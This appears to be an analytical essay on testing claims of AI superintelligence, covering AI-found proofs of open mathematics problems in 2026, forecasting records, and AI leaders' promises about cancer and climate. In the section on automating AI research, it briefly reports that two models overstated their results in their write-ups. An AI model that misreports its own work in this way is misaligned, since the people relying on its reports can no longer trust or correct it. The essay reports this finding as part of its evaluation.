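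The wording of a question can give away part of the answer, as Mercury's orbit shows. The orbit drifts slightly from the path Newton's theory predicts, and Zahavy notes that astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. That was sensible, since the same reasoning about Uranus's orbit had led them to Neptune. He thinks an AI that learns by reducing its errors would also have added a planet. Asking it what is wrong with Newton's theory would rule out that mistake. A fairer test would include anomalies that Newton's theory can explain, so that a model that always rejected the theory would get some answers wrong. The orbit of Uranus could serve this purpose for a model trained only on data up to 1845.

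### One right theory in a thousand

Suppose a model trained on text from before 1905 offers 1,000 theories of light and motion, one of which is special relativity. Examiners today could pick it out in an afternoon because they already know the theory. Physicists in 1905 would have had to test the theories one at a time, and at a month each, in random order, they would have taken about 42 years on average to reach the right one. Choosing the right theory is a large part of the discovery, and in this test the examiners would do it for the model.

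A generous supply of guesses can also make a poor guesser look good. If each theory has an independent one in a thousand chance of being right, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 is right is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

With 5,000 theories, the chance would be over 99%. The result would be far more impressive if the model had ranked its 1,000 theories and put relativity first, because a random ranking would put it first only once in a thousand tries.

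Long lists of candidates are still useful when the candidates are easy to check. ScienceBlog's *IBM, Samsung build "AI scientist" that combines theory and data* describes AI-Descartes, a program from 2023. Programs of this type can generate up to millions of candidate equations and look for those that best fit the data. AI-Descartes then checks which of them agree best with established theory. It found a good approximation to Einstein's time-dilation law, but only after people had written out the background theory as a list of axioms.

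Under Benrimoh and colleagues' protocol, a run ends as soon as the AI asserts a wrong answer, so it can't submit a list of possible answers. They also recommend limits on time and computing power. But they don't fix the number of runs, so a developer could make 1,000 attempts and announce only the one that worked. The committee would need to register every run beforehand and publish all the results.

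### Physics and general ability

AI-Descartes is a narrow system, and others have also rediscovered some physics. WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026) reports that fairly simple methods found the organising patterns behind dozens of particles in data from the 1950s and 1960s. Neither result is evidence of general-purpose capability. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* makes the same objection to Altman's test, because a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering much else.

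The Einstein Test partly avoids this by banning tuning for a particular discovery. But its first phase covers only physics and mathematics, so even ten passes might reflect only skill at finding a compact mathematical theory that explains puzzling measurements. A broader exam would test the same trained model on several subjects. With a cutoff of 1899, for example, the committee could test it on special relativity, human blood groups (1901) and continental drift (1912). These discoveries required very different kinds of evidence, although it would be harder to judge whether an answer was equivalent to the original discovery.

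The Einstein Test also supplies the question, so a machine could pass it without being able to choose a good question itself. Hassabis thinks asking the right question is the hardest part of science. Current models already do very well on questions that someone else has framed. An OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 physics problems in a test that included unpublished ones, according to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* ("Will AI achieve a breakthrough in physics?"). The article also cites the physicist Suvrat Raju, who thinks models still lack the scientific taste to choose a question worth asking.

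Einstein would pass the relativity test, but he was not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. A machine that matched him would be evidence of superintelligence only with a further step, such as Aaronson's idea of running the same mind a thousand times faster, and some reason to think the machine's ability extended well beyond physics.

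## The open mathematics problems that AI solved in 2026

An open mathematics problem avoids the main weakness of a rediscovery test, because there is no known proof to leak. It also avoids the difficulty with quantum gravity, where only new experiments could show that a theory was right. Someone who has checked every step of a proof knows that its conclusion is true. Famous open problems are therefore the clearest named problems available. Mathematicians stated them exactly, often many decades ago, for reasons unrelated to testing AI.

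Mathematicians now leave much of the work of checking proofs to computers. They write a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program accepts it only if each step follows by fixed logical rules. Somebody still has to confirm that the theorem stated in the code matches the original problem, because the program checks only the proof.

### Fluids, prime numbers and matrices

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made a question about them one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can form a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that a singularity can form, in a vortex that shrinks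 and stretches as it spins faster. Thousands of agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started work. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

The Clay Institute's official text allows several versions of the problem, and the agents settled one in which a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. Scientific American reported that many experts think of the problem without that force. It isn't clear that the method can work without it. The agents solved the problem as written, though some of these experts may call the result a loophole. A problem is written down in advance so that nobody has to argue afterwards about what people had in mind.

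The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function in a standard way to almost all complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that these other points all have a real part of exactly ½. Their positions determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628. If the conjecture is true, the formula's error for primes below a million cannot exceed about 550.

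On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with an internal version of Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. Alpöge steered the search towards certain ideas, and by his account Claude far outpaced him near the end. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a readable paper. Within a day, specialists from the Lean community had confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorem stated in Lean matched the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof used no unproven assumptions. Several independently written checking programs also accepted the proof. Other people soon cut it to 300,000 lines, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, but Alpöge admits he does not yet understand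 all of it.

The matrix multiplication problem is to determine how fast two n-by-n matrices (square grids of numbers) can be multiplied when n is large. The product has n² entries, and the school method needs n multiplications for each, or n³ in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to larger matrices reduces the exponent from 3 to the base-2 logarithm of 7, about 2.81. Decades of further work lowered it to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

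In October an OpenAI model reduced the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.25. In November OpenAI published a second AI-generated proof, which shows that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes how outside researchers had by then re-proved the October result, and how OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, but the new method requires so much extra work that nobody has found a practical case where it is faster. The November proof also means that no superintelligence could find a general method with an exponent of 2, just as none could beat a careful player at noughts and crosses.

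### Nine per cent of 4,000

The October result on matrices was part of a release of 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model, which OpenAI posted on 6 October. The manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model, or about 9%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model usually got a single prompt for each problem. An average result used about as much computing as three hours of OpenAI's best publicly available service.

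A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) ("An error forces OpenAI to withdraw three mathematical studies") reports that a wrong sign had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Lean would have caught the wrong sign, but at first only 127 of the 372 results came with Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean, found that about 45% of the papers had it by November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the unchecked proofs to be right or fixable and a few to contain serious errors.

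The number of problems attempted (4,000) matters as much as the number solved (372). Suppose two companies each announce that their AI has solved ten open problems, but one tried 20 problems and the other tried 10,000. The two lists may look equally impressive, but the first system solves half of what it tries and the second solves one problem in a thousand. Anyone deciding whether to give one of these systems another problem would need to know its success rate. OpenAI had published a list of this kind in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out at the time that it omitted the number of problems OpenAI had paid to attempt without getting a solution.

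OpenAI still has not published which of the 4,000 problems the model failed to solve, and Sutherland thinks it should. Failures concentrated in a few branches of mathematics would show where the model is weak. If they were scattered at random, a second attempt might solve many of them.

The figure of 9% could be too high or too low. The 372 include partial progress, so the share of problems that the model completely solved is smaller. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. The model may therefore have solved others. A few of the questions are also so specific that some mathematicians suspect the model made them up, in which case it could have chosen easy ones.

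For that reason, the most informative lists are those that outsiders chose in advance, such as the Clay Institute's list of seven problems. Grigori Perelman solved one in the early 2000s, and AI systems have now solved two of the remaining six. Some of the failures are also on record. In September, OpenAI started with all six and moved its agents to Navier–Stokes when that looked most promising. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes Claude's unsuccessful attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in the summer.

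In February, outside mathematicians set ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI judged at least five of its model's attempts likely to be correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). An earlier project used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better mathematical constructions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives the project's full results, including the failures.

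| Set of problems | Who chose them | Attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | The researchers using it | 67 | 23 slightly improved, 36 matched, 8 worse |
| First Proof, February 2026 | Outside mathematicians | 10 | At least 5 probably right |
| Open Millennium problems, 2026 | Clay Institute, in 2000 | 6 | 2 solved |
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI | About 4,000 | Solutions or progress on 372 |

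These rates are not comparable, because the problems differ enormously in difficulty. Comparing models requires giving them all the same list of problems. Epoch AI has built such a list from 68 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, none of which had a known solution in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, without internet access. When a problem's solution gets into training data, Epoch can drop that problem and compare all the models on the rest.

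Giving an older model the same problem is also a useful check on whether a new model is better. In May, a new OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* accepted that this was new mathematical knowledge, which its author had considered the highest bar for AI. A mathematician then got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result, so the disproof was not evidence that the new model was better than the old one.

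Experts had worked on many of the 372 problems for decades without solving them. No mathematician could make significant progress on 9% of 4,000 open problems from every branch of mathematics, so even this rate is far beyond human performance.

### What people had predicted

Both sides had mentioned the Riemann hypothesis long before November. In Bostrom's 2014 book, an AI told to prove it turns the solar system into a giant computer. The story illustrated a danger and did not forecast when a proof would come. In the 2022 debate with Pinker, Aaronson listed an AI proof among three feats that he thought would show that the future belonged more to AI than to people. In December 2024, Yudkowsky told his readers to imagine the news of an AI proof and feel the shock immediately, because the proof would certainly come unless everyone died first. He gave no date, so no event in 2026 could have proved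 him wrong.

Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a post in which Yudkowsky, after the proof, called the hypothesis "the singular math result that had been named, in advance" as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He is right that people often named it, which answers the suspicion that AI companies pick out whichever famous problems turn out to be easy. But a test also requires saying in advance what would follow from a proof and how likely a proof would be if superintelligence were still far away, and hardly anyone had written down either.

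Sceptics had been more specific about what AI couldn't do, and most of them were wrong about the pace. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had actually found solutions that were already published. Bloomberg Opinion's *OpenAI's Latest 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) concluded that language models "mostly pretend to be good at reasoning" and that real breakthroughs would probably need other approaches, such as neurosymbolic AI, which combines learned models with explicit logical rules. Within a year, language models had solved Navier–Stokes and made progress on hundreds of other open problems. The column could be defended on the grounds that a language model working with Lean is neurosymbolic, but in the Navier–Stokes case the agents found the argument before it was translated into Lean.

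Professional mathematicians' predictions were little better. Daniel Litt, of Toronto, said in January 2026 that AI was at about the level of contest problems, a view that was obsolete by May according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026). About five weeks before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao suggested that a proof needed something beyond current AI and might come in 2050. A week before the proof, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

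The superforecasters' figure can be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. If an advocate of rapid progress had given the same event a 50% chance, the proof would favour the advocate's view of the pace by five to one, which is fairly strong evidence from one observation. The proof is much weaker evidence about Pinker's view that AI is a collection of gadgets, because he never claimed that a gadget for mathematics was impossible.

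Some apparently good predictions deserve less credit. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet Litt at even odds that a proof would exist by the end of 2026, and he won $200. The bet did not require an AI to find the proof, and another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, already had a draft of about 900 pages written without AI, though by his own account it still had problems. A blogger named Myk published a story in July in which the hypothesis was settled on 21 November, one day late, but in the same story someone overturns Gödel's theorems in February. Correct predictions also need to be weighed against the total number made, because among thousands of guesses about AI, some will get the date right by chance.

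Several people changed their minds. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, whose formula for universal intelligence appeared in 2007, raised his probability of artificial general intelligence by 2028 from 50% to 65% during the run of autumn results. Aaronson now thinks for the first time that a solution to P versus NP may be approaching, according to the Romanian article *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* ("A famous mathematician is amazed by recent AI discoveries"). This Millennium problem asks whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. A betting market's probability of a solution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz called the rise an overreaction. He hardly changed his own expectations, because earlier results had already changed them.

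### Proving theorems and inventing training methods

The systems that produced these proofs were general-purpose, unlike narrow systems such as Deep Blue. The Riemann proof came from a version of Claude, a family of models that people also use to write letters and computer code, and OpenAI's model worked in fields from geometry to logic with little special prompting. But the achievements are all in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so they are compatible with the jaggedness that Alexander and Pinker argued about.

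Mathematics may also be unusually easy for AI to master, because a developer can reward a model for every proof that passes a check and repeat this millions of times without waiting for lab results or court rulings. Understanding AI suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle with a task like planning a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes AI research.

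These views can be tested against each other, and Epoch AI had run a small version of the test before the Riemann proof appeared. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on 7 October 2026, asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. Epoch could measure success clearly by comparing how much each method improved on the starting point. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

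This counts against Yudkowsky's expectation, since researchers can test a training method. It also conflicts with the claim by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis", as ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports. Wang may be right about how difficult the work is for people, but ever since calculators, that has been a poor guide to how well machines can do a task.

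The evidence is limited, though, because Epoch set only one task, and the two models that had not seen the answer were weaker than the unreleased ones behind the autumn proofs. A stronger test would give the model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis several research tasks whose human solutions were still unpublished. If it matched the human methods on most of them, the view that mathematics is a special case would be hard to defend. If it got only a tenth of the way to matching them each time, the Riemann proof would look much more like the product of a system specialized in mathematics.

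### Whether superintelligence has arrived

In March 2026, before any of the autumn results, the economics writer Noah Smith argued in *Superintelligence is already here, today* that AI systems had already become superintelligent. Computers have long had superhuman speed and memory, and language models added a roughly human command of language and ideas. One system can therefore read a whole scientific literature in minutes, which no person can do. Smith doesn't think AI has to beat people at everything to be superintelligent, and he points out that people run the planet even though chimpanzees have better short-term memory.

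Smith makes a good case that an uneven system could be enormously powerful, but he does not show that it would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires great superiority in virtually all domains of interest. Smith thinks that AI may never become much better than thoughtful people at judgement or taste. If he is right, and if judgement and taste count as domains of interest, superintelligence may never arrive by Bostrom's standard.

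After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there was still no "level-5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that one reader answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun's examples show that AI falls short of people at some tasks, but they count less against a claim about intellectual work only, and Musk had not specified what he meant by superintelligence.

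Two days after the proof, Wang wrote that superintelligence is "arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports his view that the gaps keeping AI from greatly surpassing people in every field "are no longer intelligence" but know-how, plumbing and experimentation. This is hard to test. If an AI designs a drug that fails, Wang can say it lacked know-how, not intelligence, much as Popper's psychoanalyst could explain whatever anyone did. Bostrom's definition doesn't allow that excuse, because it is about performance, and a surgeon who lacks know-how performs badly. Wang also predicted that AI would probably become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field. That could turn out to be false, and it would be a useful forecast if he added a date and a way to measure contributions.

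After the mistaken GPT-5 announcement, Gary Marcus wrote in *Erdosgate* that solving a whole batch of unsolved Erdős problems "would indeed be a big deal". In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that even correct solutions to open problems are not evidence of general intelligence. They complained that other people had weakened the term "artificial general intelligence" until it meant high benchmark scores or economically useful work. It originally meant flexible and reliable competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones.

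The two statements are consistent, because a result can be a big deal without showing general intelligence. The complaint about weakened definitions is fair, and it also applies to Smith's use of "superintelligence". But Quattrociocchi and colleagues ask for robustness, dependable generalisation and resistance to systematic failure without saying how much of each would be enough. People also make systematic mistakes, so a critic could keep finding failures in any machine indefinitely.

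Advocates and sceptics can both change their standards to fit the results. An advocate can lower the standard until existing systems meet it, or attribute each failure to a shortage of something other than intelligence. A sceptic can name a hard task and then, once a machine has done it, decide that the task never needed real intelligence. Aaronson predicted in October that some people would dismiss the OpenAI results as either "AI slop" or trivial puzzles. The first charge is easy to settle if the proof has passed Lean. The second is hard to take seriously because specialists had spent whole careers on some of the problems.

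Changing a test is sometimes a reasonable response to its result. People once thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion, but Deep Blue did it without any, so it was reasonable to stop using chess as a test. A sceptic could say the same about the Riemann hypothesis, but would have to admit that a machine can do the most admired kind of human thinking without being generally intelligent. The sceptic also has to put the replacement test on record before the next result. LeCun has at least named some tasks, and a general-purpose system that learned to drive in an unfamiliar city after 20 hours of practice would be hard for him to explain. Wang and Musk have not named a task that would prove them wrong if their superintelligence could not do it by the end of 2027.

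## Promises to cure disease and fix the climate

The people who run AI companies have promised that very powerful AI will cure diseases and fix the climate. But unlike a mathematical proof, which is finished once a computer has checked it, a cancer drug has to work in patients, and a climate plan needs governments to carry it out. Similar promises were made before these companies existed. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2005 that people would reverse ageing, stop pollution and end world hunger.

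### Grading the promises

Sam Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age", published on 23 September 2024, said superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" (reprinted in Cyzone, *Sam Altman最新雄文*, "Sam Altman's latest great essay"). Three thousand days from publication would end in December 2032, and five thousand in June 2038. Altman expected "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all of physics" to "eventually become commonplace" (Fortune, 2024). M.G. Siegler of Spyglass joked about these "modest goals" and pointed out that the vague timelines lower the risk of under-delivering.

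Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was much more specific. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that "powerful AI" would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He listed the results he expected and warned that the list would almost certainly be wrong in its details. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, gave some nearer dates.

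| Promise | Is the problem clear? | Quantity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2024: fix the climate | No | None | "Eventually" |
| Altman, 2024: discover all of physics | No | "All" | "Eventually" |
| Altman, 2024: establish a space colony | Fairly | None | "Eventually" |
| Altman, 2025: AI with novel insights | No | None | 2026, "likely" |
| Altman, 2025: robots that do real-world tasks | No | None | 2027, "may" |
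| Amodei: eliminate most cancer | Yes | Deaths and new cases down by 95% or more | 5–10 years after powerful AI |
| Amodei: prevent and treat infectious disease | Yes | "Nearly all" | 5–10 years after powerful AI |
| Amodei: prevent Alzheimer's disease | Yes | None | 5–10 years after powerful AI |
| Amodei: cure mental illness | Fairly | "Most" | 5–10 years after powerful AI |
| Amodei: double the human lifespan | Yes | To 150 years | 5–10 years after powerful AI |
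| Amodei: make it cheaper to limit climate change | Fairly | "Far less costly" | 5–10 years after powerful AI |

Altman's forecast that AI would produce "novel insights" in 2026 came true when AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, though the phrase is so loose that a far smaller result would have satisfied it. In his 2025 essay he did not mention the climate, and he added a condition to his earlier promise. He had written in 2024 that people could do "quite a lot" with nearly limitless intelligence and abundant energy, and he now wrote that they could in theory have anything if they also had "good governance". Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence.

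Amodei's dates depend on when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. He defined it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated this definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. AI has now done one of his examples, proving unsolved theorems. Whether it can do another, writing "extremely good novels", is a matter of taste. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026, the deadline for his promises would fall between the end of 2031 and the end of 2036. If it hasn't arrived, they have no deadline yet, so readers can't hold him to them until he says when it arrived.

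The cancer promise is the easiest to check, and it goes further than Amodei's reasoning supports. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and concludes that human scientists are already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. A 95% fall would take 148 years, so making a century of progress at the present rate in a decade would not be enough. To fall by 95% in ten years, the death rate would have to drop by about 26% a year, which would soon be obvious in national statistics.

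Nobody could confirm the promise of a doubled lifespan by its deadline of five to ten years, because a person who was 75 when the treatment appeared would need another 75 years to reach 150. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people might achieve the doubling in that time and not yet know it.

### Many dimensions and a hundred governments

Tanya de Villiers-Botha, a philosopher at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, wrote *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* partly in response to Altman's essay. It is a chapter in *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, a Springer book on AI ethics. The university dates the chapter to 2025, while the bookseller jpc lists the book for May 2026.

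Like Pinker, de Villiers-Botha rejects a single scale of intelligence, and points to caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees, whose abilities suit their different ways of life. Extra abilities can be a burden, because they use energy and bring in more information to sort through. Anyone who promises that superintelligence will fix something therefore has to specify which abilities it would have and why they would help.

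The argument continues that a machine with every possible ability might answer too late, so a useful one has to ignore most information and concentrate on what matters, as every known intelligent creature does. But its designers would have to limit it without knowing which abilities the solution requires, and they might leave some of those out.

The argument about the unlimited machine does not apply to Amodei, who never proposed one. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is limited in much the way the chapter recommends. The point about missing abilities is harder to dismiss, although it is somewhat weaker now than when the chapter appeared. De Villiers-Botha saw no good reason to assume that fluency with language would lead to scientific creativity, but language models have since found proofs that specialists had sought for decades. It is still unknown whether they would be equally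 good at persuading a parliament.

The chapter's best argument is that cutting emissions is a coordination problem, and more intelligence would not change the incentives. Suppose there are a hundred similar countries, and each country's cuts cost it $10 billion and prevent $30 billion of damage, spread evenly over all hundred. A country that acts alone pays $10 billion and avoids only $0.3 billion of damage. If all of them act, each avoids $30 billion of damage for the same $10 billion. Every government can work this out, but each still has a reason to let the others pay.

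Cheaper technology would change these incentives. In the example, a country would gain from acting alone once its cost fell below $0.3 billion, a reduction of 97%. Amodei gives essentially this answer. He accepts that technology is not the only obstacle, but expects AI-assisted research on clean energy and carbon removal to make emissions cuts so cheap that many objections disappear. He and de Villiers-Botha disagree less than they seem to, because she also allows that a machine might find a cheap and easy solution, but thinks there is a significant chance that it won't. However, she makes the task harder than it needs to be by requiring solutions that are morally acceptable to everyone, a standard no climate policy has ever met.

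The vagueness of the climate promises makes it hard to weigh them against the emissions from AI. De Villiers-Botha cites Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who favoured committing fully to data centres for AI, arguing that the world would miss its climate goals anyway. Anyone weighing that proposal can measure the emissions from a power station, but they would also need to know how much warming the AI would prevent and by when. Neither Altman nor Amodei gave a figure. "Fixing the climate" could mean ending net emissions or returning temperatures to their 1850 level, which would be much harder.

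### Kelly's "thinkism" and Amodei's five limits

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, objects to the idea that science mostly lacks thinking, which he calls "thinkism" in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He argues that no intelligence could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every published paper, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments, many of which produce contradictory results and lead to more experiments, and greater intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster. Pinker made a similar point against Aaronson.

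An advocate might reply that a superintelligence could simulate the experiments. Kelly argues that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that researchers still have to check it against reality at real-world speed. A simulation of every molecule in a body would run slower than the body. Kelly is right about complete simulations, but useful ones can leave out nearly everything. Astronomers can quickly calculate an eclipse centuries ahead because they can ignore almost every fact about the moon except its motion. Nobody knows how much a simulation of a human cell could safely leave out.

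Amodei agrees with more of this than Kelly's target would. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and lists five things that limit what it can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a huge increase in computing power barely extends a forecast.
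- Laws, habits and governments hold things up.
- Physical laws are absolute.

Unlike Kelly, he expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, for example by inventing a cell test that replaces a slow animal test. He also thinks that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that more talent could produce such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

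Amodei's main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. He says that biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, and took another 25 years to see what they could do with it. The history is less favourable to him, because researchers only noticed the repeated DNA in 1987, and experiments did not show that it was part of an immune system until 2007. The editing tool followed in 2012. Cleverer people might have shortened those last five years, but researchers spent most of the 25 finding out what CRISPR was, which took laboratory work and databases of viral genes.

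### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out how little a computer gains from speeding up one part of its work. The same arithmetic applies to any project whose stages follow one another. If a fraction p of the time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, that 30% of this is thinking, and that the rest is laboratory work and trials. An AI then does the thinking a thousand times faster. The three years of thinking shrink to about a day, and the other seven years remain:

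10 × (0.7 + 0.3/1000) = 7.003 years

The programme is about 1.43 times as fast, and an infinitely fast thinker would save only one more day. The tenfold acceleration that Amodei predicts would cut the programme from ten years to one, so the seven years of experiments and trials would also have to shrink sevenfold.

Amodei estimates that a drug that works very well could take about a year from start to finish. He argues that trials are slow mostly because today's drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Sample-size calculations support the link between weak drugs and large trials. Suppose that half of the patients with some disease die within a year, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual standard of evidence. They need about 3,100 patients if the drug cuts deaths from 50% to 45%, but only about 110 if it cuts them to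 25%. An effect five times as large therefore needs about one twenty-eighth as many patients, who can be recruited much faster.

Better thinking can also prevent wasted trials. If one candidate drug in ten works and a company tests them one at a time in seven-year programmes, it will need ten attempts on average, or 70 years. If an AI raises the success rate to one in two, the company will need two attempts on average, or 14 years, even though each programme still takes seven years. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that AI can compare old results with new hypotheses on a scale no person could match, and so improve the design of the next experiment. Amdahl's formula leaves this out because it assumes that the thinking has no effect on how much other work there is to do.

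Trials can shrink only so far. In a trial with 110 patients, only 55 take the drug, and there is a 95% chance that none of them would suffer a side effect that strikes one person in a thousand. Amodei cites the mRNA Covid vaccines, which by his count regulators approved in nine months. Those trials moved quickly partly because so many people were catching the disease. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to wait for untreated people to develop it, however good the drug is.

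Amodei hopes for a reliable biomarker of ageing, a bodily measurement that shows how fast a person is ageing, so that researchers needn't wait for people to die to see whether a treatment works. Researchers could use blood samples from old studies to check quickly whether a marker predicts an early death. But a drug might improve the marker without slowing ageing, and researchers would have to follow treated people for years to rule that out.

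Running many programmes at once could produce more drugs, but not sooner. A hundred programmes of seven years each could produce a hundred drugs in year seven, but none in year three. They would also compete for laboratories and patients. Amodei accepts that some delay is unavoidable, and doubts that a century of progress could ever fit into one year.

### Proteins and mammograms

Several of the promised benefits may not need a superintelligence, or even a general-purpose system. Proteins are long chains that fold into shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a narrow system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of links in the chain, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, describes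 protein folding as a "root node" problem, one whose solution allows progress on many others.

AlphaFold succeeded on an exact question, and it could learn from excellent data on protein shapes that experimenters had spent half a century collecting. According to Stanford HAI (2026), the clearest AI breakthroughs in science still tend to come in fields with good existing data. Many of the promised cures lack comparable data. Knowing a protein's shape also doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

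A narrow AI system for breast cancer screening has produced results in patients. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, so the share missed fell by about a quarter. False alarms did not increase. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 ecancer report.

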